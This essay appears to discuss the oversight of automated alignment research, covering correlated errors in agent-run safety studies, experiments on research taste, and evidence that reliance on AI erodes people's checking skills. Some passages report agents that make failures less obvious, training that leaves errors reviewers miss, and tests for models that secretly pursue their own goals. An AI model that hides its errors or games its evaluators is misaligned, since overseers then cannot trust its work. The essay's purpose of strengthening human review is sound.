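Theoretical computer scientists are trying a different way to make sure a person understands the result. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, requires a video with every paper submitted for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the requirement to AI tools making it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* asks for a 20-to-30-minute talk on the problem, its context, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but one of them has to give the talk and appear in the recording.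 Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

The video can test whether somebody knows what the theorem means and why its assumptions are reasonable, which a proof checker can't test. Live questions would be a stricter test, because an author could rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote. The video doesn't test whether the proof is correct. Authors can't use it to repair an error or supply a missing proof, and reviewers don't have to watch it. STOC's public list contains 1,665 papers, so watching all the videos would take at least 555 hours. STOC calls its new rules experiments, and the deadline for videos passed only in mid-November 2026, so it's too early to know how well they work. An alignment team could easily copy the idea by having one member explain each important result to colleagues and answer their questions before anyone relies on it.

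### Errors on fuzzy tasks

A proof checker can't verify most judgements in alignment research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses what could happen when agents take over those judgements too. It considers a plan in which each generation of agents works with people on the research needed to align the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. If that probability is high enough, the developer puts the new agents to work, and they then help assess their successors.

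The paper's warning that such an assessment could be badly wrong depends on a distinction between two sorts of fuzzy task. People find it hard to define what makes something a picture of a bus, but they recognise one reliably, so they can easily supervise a system that looks for buses. Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise because people's judgements about them are systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. Physicists could keep testing the idea, and an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon it. Alignment researchers may not get that chance, because if they wrongly conclude that a powerful system is safe, they may discover the error only after the system has done serious harm.

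The paper singles out two of these tasks. One is deciding how much a test reveals about the property researchers care about. They can't safely put a powerful system in a position to do great damage and watch what it does, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models or measurements of a network's activations, and judge how far the results apply. This judgement is part of what Carlsmith calls conceptual research. The other task is combining many uncertain results into one estimate.

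Agents already make some of these judgements inside work that looks routine. An agent that searches for bad behaviour must choose which behaviours to look for, how to set up each test and how to interpret an ambiguous reply. A person who makes only the final decision therefore relies on many small decisions the agent has made.

The paper gives five reasons why errors in agents' work may be harder to spot than those in people's:

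1. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain are mostly ones that people don't notice.
2. Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't make and so don't look for.
3. Agents share weights, training methods and data, so their separate studies are more likely to be wrong in the same way.
4. Agents produce so much research that connections between the studies are harder to see.
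5. Aligning much more capable systems may require arguments that people can't follow at all.

The harm from training agents for approval depends on what they learn. Suppose some drafts contain 90 errors that reviewers would notice and 10 that they wouldn't. If training removes 81 of the noticeable errors and none of the others, 19 remain. The drafts are much better, but reviewers who used to catch 90% of the errors now catch only 47%. They still miss 10 errors, as before. Training increases that number only if agents also learn to make errors less noticeable, or if reviewers relax because the drafts look clean. Greenblatt's agents often worked around a failure by making it less obvious, which is some evidence that agents can learn to hide errors.

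If the same agents write ten times as many drafts of this quality, reviewers who catch the same share of errors will miss 100 instead of 10. They will probably miss a larger share as they tire.

The paper's example of an inhuman mistake is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test what the experiment is about. This seems the most manageable of the five problems, because a program can search for such names once somebody has thought of the danger. But models can also pick up subtler clues about who wrote a text, which a human reviewer probably wouldn't check for. Teams can refuse arguments that nobody can follow if they have an alternative, but the paper warns that they may not have one for very capable systems.

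These are reasons to expect a difference, but the paper doesn't measure one. It also gives little weight to agents' strengths, such as finding bugs that human reviewers miss. Even if agents made fewer errors than people in every study, combining the studies could still lead to a wrong conclusion.

### Ten studies and one assumption

Suppose ten studies each test a new model for dangerous behaviour, and the model passes them all. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds that the model is safe as follows:

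new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the model is safe) / (chance of the evidence if it is unsafe).

If a safe model is twice as likely as an unsafe one to pass each study, each pass doubles the odds that the model is safe. Ten independent passes multiply those odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A researcher who began with even odds would then put the chance that the model is unsafe at about one in a thousand.

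But suppose all ten studies use the same AI grader, and there is a 20% chance that it can't recognise the dangerous behaviour. In that case, an unsafe model passes as often as a safe one, and the ten passes are worthless. Compared with a safe model, the chance that an unsafe one passes all ten is

0.8 × (1 / 1,024) + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.201.

The ten studies therefore multiply the odds that the model is safe by 1 / 0.201, or about 5. If the odds were even to begin with, the chance that the model is unsafe is now about one in six. Multiplying the results as if the studies were independent is an error even if each study is free of mistakes and reports its uncertainty accurately.

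If *q* is the chance that the shared assumption is false and *n* is the number of studies, the factor is

1 / ((1 − *q*) / 2ⁿ + *q*).

This value never exceeds 1/*q*, however many studies the agents run. It is already 3.3 with three studies and would still be only 5 with a thousand. Spending the effort differently helps much more.

| Evidence | Factor by which the odds of safety rise |
|---|---|
| Ten independent studies | 1,024 |
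| Ten studies with one grader that has a 20% chance of being blind to the behaviour | about 5 |
| A thousand studies with that grader | about 5 |
| Five studies with that grader and five with another that has the same chance of failing, for unrelated reasons | about 20 |
| Ten studies with one grader, after tests have cut the chance of failure to 2% | about 48 |

Agents make it easy to add studies, so teams may be tempted to add more even though this helps least. Testing the grader on examples of the dangerous behaviour could help more than any number of additional passes.

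The result also depends almost entirely on the 20%. At 10%, the factor would be about 10, and at 40% it would be 2.5. None of the ten studies contains this percentage, so someone has to estimate it from experience with similar graders.

An agent can easily list the graders, datasets and techniques that several studies share, but unwritten assumptions are much harder to find. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the hypothetical example of ten papers that all rely on the persona selection model, roughly the theory that training selects one of the many characters a language model can play. Researchers who accept the theory may not think of it as an assumption. A second AI system may not either, because AI judges often make the same errors as each other.

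Comparing studies two at a time can miss links between them. When two fair coins are tossed, the result of each toss and whether the two match are three facts. Any two of them are independent, but together they determine the third. Studies can be linked in the same way. Links can also appear suddenly, such as when a new model gains an ability that all the earlier studies assumed it lacked.

The paper considers having an agent select a few key studies so that people have less to combine, but then people have to trust the selection. It also points to the networks that safety engineers draw to show which pieces of evidence depend on one another. It further suggests having agents run a few new studies designed to capture what a large body of research has found. Breaking the assessment into smaller questions is the usual idea for supervising work that is too hard to judge whole, but it doesn't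 solve the problem because existing methods can't satisfactorily put related answers back together.

A reviewer can start without any of this by asking what single mistake would make all the studies wrong at once. An agent can suggest candidates, but the reviewer needs to know the field well enough to add some that the agent missed and to estimate how likely each one is.

### How far experts agree

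Researchers often call this kind of judgement research taste. If it is a skill that people must keep, experienced researchers should at least tend to agree with one another. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether they agree on one part of it, choosing between proposals for AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5 and noted how confident they were. Four of them judged the proposals for each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each person's preferences with those of the other pair, who hadn't taken part in that person's discussion.

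Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, about what chance would produce. Agreement was 59% among judgements they held with strong confidence. Discussion alone didn't help, as agreement afterwards was 49% across all confidence levels. But among judgements people still held with strong confidence after discussion, it was 68%. Discussion and strong confidence together seem to improve agreement more than either alone, though the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons and could easily be off by ten points.

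In 17% of cases, people disagreed because one had misread the proposal, and in 9% because one didn't know of relevant earlier work. More often, they expected different things of a technique or of future AI systems (23%), or weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently (21%). More time or an AI assistant could fix many of the misreadings and gaps in knowledge. An experiment might settle some of the differences in expectation, but not the differences in how people weigh the three criteria.

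For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident in their choice and had given the proposals scores at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. This is approximate because often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so they had to combine scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. Because the test used only clear cases, neither figure is a good guide to how often researchers agree on proposals in general.

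The highest-scoring model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, made the same choice as the researchers 60% of the time. The others did about as well as chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of agents. The margin of error is roughly ten points either way, so the test can't rank the models.

Part of the gap may arise because the models tended to prefer whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although their instructions told them not to focus on this. Developers may be able to correct this habit. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18, where they answered the same question, right. When the researchers hid the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

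One reader objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The people had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them with a colleague, which comes to ten minutes per proposal. Each model judged alone, did fairly little reasoning and, as far as the reader could tell, couldn't search the web. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it used more effort, so even more effort might have raised it further.

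A longer test would still measure only agreement among experts, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research. If a model picks the proposal that would have turned out better but the researchers preferred the other, the model is marked wrong.

Models do much better on tests that have a result to measure. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. The model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote the code. A researcher who reaches the same score as another with half the computing power counts as having twice the taste. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 had 2.3 times the taste of the best expert on each problem, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs also cost about a thirtieth as much. Its predecessor, Opus 5, had scored near chance on TASTE.

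The models may be good at choosing experiments when they get feedback and poor at judging research without it. Or the preferences in TASTE may reflect these ten researchers' habits as much as the quality of the proposals. The two studies can't distinguish between these explanations, and neither shows that experts with good taste catch errors that AI systems miss.

If a small pilot experiment can show which of two proposals is better, a team should run it rather than rely on anyone's taste. When no pilot can show this, the results from TASTE support having two people score the proposals separately, discuss them, and act only on the preferences they still hold confidently after the discussion. Another pair of researchers would still disagree with about a third of those preferences.

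## Whether checking skills last without unaided practice

Researchers may not need to deliberately practise the skills they use to check AI-produced work. Reading agents' work every day might maintain those skills. Researchers might also let a skill lapse and relearn it when needed, as some Anthropic staff expect to do.

Both ideas concern people who already have the skill. Someone who joins the field now and has agents write all their code from the first week may never acquire it. Most experiments with AI have studied learners, so they show more about failing to acquire a skill than about losing one.

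### Learning a library with an assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 52 software developers learned Trio, a Python library they had never used, for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had instructions and web search, and half also had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution on request. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, such as writing a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. A 14-question quiz, taken without AI, then tested whether they could find errors in code, read code and explain the library's concepts.

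The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. With so few people, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 27 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but chance could explain that difference. However, four people without AI ran out of time, and nobody with AI did.

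The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code reading. This comparison wasn't planned in advance, so it is only suggestive. A plausible explanation is that the typical developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical developer with AI. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio starts a task and waits for it, so fixing them meant learning an idea that the quiz later tested.

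More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic, which supported the research, describes them as mostly junior. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so experienced programmers apparently also learned less about something new when they used AI. That is relevant to alignment researchers, who often have to learn new tools.

### Six ways of using the assistant

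Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
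| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The seven people who asked only about concepts had to turn each answer into working code. They ran into many errors, fixed them on their own, and scored about as well as the developers without AI. The four who relied on the assistant for debugging let it diagnose their errors, and they took the longest and learned the least. Time spent typing doesn't seem to have helped by itself, since people who retyped the assistant's code scored no better than people who pasted it.

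The table can't show that asking conceptual questions caused the higher scores, because people chose how to use the assistant. Developers who are curious about how Trio works will probably ask about concepts and remember the answers, while those who are lost will ask the assistant to fix their code and might have done badly on the quiz without AI too. The groups are also very small. Based on the spread of scores across the whole trial, the margin of error is roughly 29 percentage points for an average over two people and about 15 for an average over seven. To find out whether conceptual questions help, researchers would have to randomly assign people to ask them.

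A lower score per task also doesn't mean that AI users learn less overall. Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, notes that someone who learns 75% as much from each task will keep up by finishing a third more tasks, though he isn't sure that this happens in practice. The argument could hold for general familiarity with a code base, but it is less convincing for debugging, because people whose assistant fixes every error get no practice in fixing errors, however many tasks they finish.

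The trial lasted about an hour, and the quiz followed immediately. Participants had no reason to remember Trio the next day. The assistant was GPT-4o, an old model that answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because they require even less participation from the user. They describe their result as an "erosion" of skills, but the participants did not know Trio before the trial, so they had no knowledge of it to lose.

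### Learners in other fields

Other experiments have found a similar gap between performing with help and learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomised trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Access to an AI tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48%, but students who had the tutor did 17% worse in an exam without it than students who had never had it. In a 12-week chess study reported by INSEAD Knowledge, students who could request AI help at any time improved by 30%, while students whose help was rationed by the system improved by 64%. The students with unlimited access kept asking for more help even though they knew they were relying on it too much.

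The same review of skill formation describes a trial with 968 people, in which participants practised empathic communication while an AI system evaluated and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. In that trial the person did the work and the AI reviewed it, which is the reverse of what is becoming normal in alignment research.

Doctors have begun to call the failure to acquire a skill "never-skilling", to distinguish it from deskilling, the loss of a skill through disuse. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* reports that a May 2026 article in *Nature Medicine* adds a third category, mis-skilling, in which a trainee learns an AI system's error as fact. In alignment research, a newcomer might conclude from agents' code that a program can safely skip missing verdicts, and then approve the program that lost fifty answers. The *Nature Medicine* article acknowledges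 that it has no direct evidence from medical training. It recommends that trainees first become competent without AI, then learn how far to trust it, and only then use it under supervision.

### What airline pilots kept and lost

Aviation has the longest record of skilled people supervising machines. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, most of them in aircraft whose computers track the plane's position and steer it along a programmed route.

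Their hand-flying had held up well. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and its guidance display switched off. Yet when they flew the arrival that way, they strayed off course on just one of 48 assigned courses, and their speed and altitude errors weren't significantly more frequent than with the autopilot on. (With so few attempts, the test could have missed a moderate decline.)

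The pilots did worse when they had to keep track of where they were. None of them had recently practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer. All but one could still tune the equipment and reach the beacon, but then seven misjudged where they had to abandon the landing, six didn't fly the published heading from there, and three descended below the minimum permitted altitude. Only one completed the whole exercise without an error.

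The researchers also secretly disabled the warning system and made instruments fail. The pilots nearly always remarked that something was wrong. But when one altimeter was faulty, five of them didn't compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five left their assigned altitude. When a heading indicator was faulty, only nine of the 16 diagnosed the problem. The equivalent in debugging is noticing an unexpected result but not running the test that would explain it.

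Pilots who had practised such failures in their airline's regular training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may cover only a few familiar failures. If so, researchers who practise on the same few bugs every year probably won't get better at finding other kinds.

The experiment has no earlier measurements of the same pilots, so some may never have been good at these tasks. A 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, which Casner and colleagues summarise, partly addresses this problem. Its pilots trained until they were proficient, stopped flying for four months and were then tested again. They handled the controls almost as well as before, but had become significantly worse at cognitive tasks, such as recalling procedures, calculating in their heads and recognising abnormal situations.

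Checking research is much more like those cognitive tasks than like handling the controls. A reviewer has to keep track of what a study has established, estimate what a result should be and recognise when it looks wrong. The comparison is limited because a reviewer can stop, look up a formula and come back the next morning, while a pilot has seconds to react.

### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

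The most cited evidence that AI makes experts worse comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

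The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% afterwards. The 95% interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. This skill is close to the one a reviewer needs, since the doctor has to spot something that nobody has pointed out.

But the drop may not be a loss of skill. The study wasn't randomised, and the patients differed between the two periods. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which left room for more patients from the waiting list, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a 2026 paper on AI and human judgement, adds that neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced adenomas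 fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of skill.

Two other details in the study support this. After AI was introduced, doctors still did 47% of the examinations without it, so they had plenty of unaided practice. And even with AI, the detection rate was only 25.3%, lower than the unaided rate before AI was introduced. The system may have made up for about half of what the doctors had lost. But it's also possible that the later patients had fewer adenomas, or that the doctors were busier and hurried.

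Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. That seems more likely than forgetting. To rule out other changes over time, they argue that the skills of such experienced doctors would hardly change in three months, and this also counts against a rapid loss of ability. If the problem is attention, extra practice may do little for it. The equivalent in alignment research would be someone who could find a flaw but no longer looks carefully because an audit agent usually does.

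### Experienced programmers and researchers

There is less direct evidence about people who check AI-written code. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed professional engineers over time and found that their work shifted modestly towards verification. It recorded how the engineers perceived their work and didn't test what they could do without the assistant.

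*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports a three-wave survey and interprets the results as an erosion of skill. However, the survey measured how confident people felt about solving problems and verifying answers. People may lose confidence because they have become worse at these tasks, or because working with AI has taught them how often they are wrong.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that there is not yet causal evidence of deskilling in software engineering. No study seems to have followed alignment researchers over time and tested what they can still find without AI. But Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes accountants who had used an automated system for more than ten years and, when it was taken away, no longer knew how to do several routine tasks.

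### Is reviewing enough practice?

Some evidence suggests that people can keep their checking skills by checking, without unaided practice. In the Trio experiment, the AI users came closest to the other participants on code reading, the part of the work they still did. In the study by Casner and colleagues, pilots whose thoughts wandered from the flight more often also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues interpret this as evidence that pilots who actively follow what the computer is doing keep their skills. But with only 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, and easily distracted pilots may make more errors regardless of what they do on ordinary flights.

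Supervising well is also difficult, because it is hard to concentrate on a system that seldom fails. Airlines expect pilots to check the computer's work, for example by roughly calculating where to begin the descent. Even so, the pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the flight computer was navigating, compared with 5% when they had to do the navigating themselves.

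The closest test of whether using automation maintains a skill is a small experiment on flight planning. In *Cognitive skill degradation*, Volz (2018) compared people who relied on an automated aid to different degrees over nine weeks. Using the aid wasn't enough to maintain their planning skills, and calculation and estimation were especially likely to decline. After a period without planning by hand, people took longer and found the work harder. But using an aid that produces a plan is different from having to check the plan, so the experiment doesn't settle whether reviewers who redo the calculations keep their skills.

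As agents improve, reviewing their work gives researchers less practice at finding errors. Suppose a researcher reviews 20 results a month. If one in five contains a serious error, they see four such errors a month. If one in 50 does, they see one every two and a half months. And if they notice only 30% of them, about the rate at which the *BMJ*'s reviewers found planted errors, they catch one about every eight months. They learn nothing from the errors they miss, because nobody points them out.

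On this evidence, reading agents' work probably maintains the ability to read it. It is less likely to maintain the ability to diagnose a strange result or estimate what a result should be, unless the reviewer tries to do so before seeing the agent's answer. In the sycophancy study, a researcher could use the raw replies to estimate how often the model gave way, and write down two or three explanations for anything odd, before opening the agent's analysis. Doing this small part of the work would take perhaps half an hour. Goedecke suggests that engineers may one day need to spend 20% of their time studying their code by hand. No experiment yet shows how much practice is enough.

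Newcomers probably need more unaided practice, because someone who has never run a study has little to base an estimate on. They should probably run a few small studies themselves, including the debugging, and use AI mainly to explain concepts. The evidence for this comes from experiments with programmers and students that lasted hours or weeks.

### Relearning a skill in time

In principle, a skill lost through disuse is easier to deal with than one never acquired, because the person can go back to practising it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, makes this point and adds that deskilling is the most visible of the three problems, since people's scores fall on tests they used to pass. But the decline is visible only if somebody gives the tests. Alignment researchers have no rule comparable to the American limits on how long pilots can go without flying. Pilots can go almost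 two years before they lose the right to fly alone by sight, but only six months before they lose the right to fly by instruments, which is more mentally demanding.

Neither the pilot study nor the colonoscopy study measured how quickly a skill comes back. Relearning may well be quick for someone who once knew a subject thoroughly. But a refresher can wear off, as the *BMJ* reviewers' training did within six months. If a team discovers that its skills have faded while it is deciding whether to release a model, even a few weeks of relearning may be too long.

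A team could test its members every few months with a small study that contains planted flaws, preferably ones that current AI checkers miss. It would have to make sure that members work without AI, because in two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot experiments, 25% to 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. The flaws should change each time so that people don't learn to recognise them.

The same tests could show whether reviewing is enough to maintain checking skills. A trial would randomly assign researchers either to only review agents' work or to also do some of the work unaided, and would test them at the start and again after a year. It would need about 230 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the one in the Trio experiment, or roughly half as many people if first and second scores were closely correlated. That is more than most alignment teams have,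 so several organisations would have to take part. A team that tests only its own members should pool their scores, because one person who finds six of ten flaws in spring and four in autumn may just have been unlucky.
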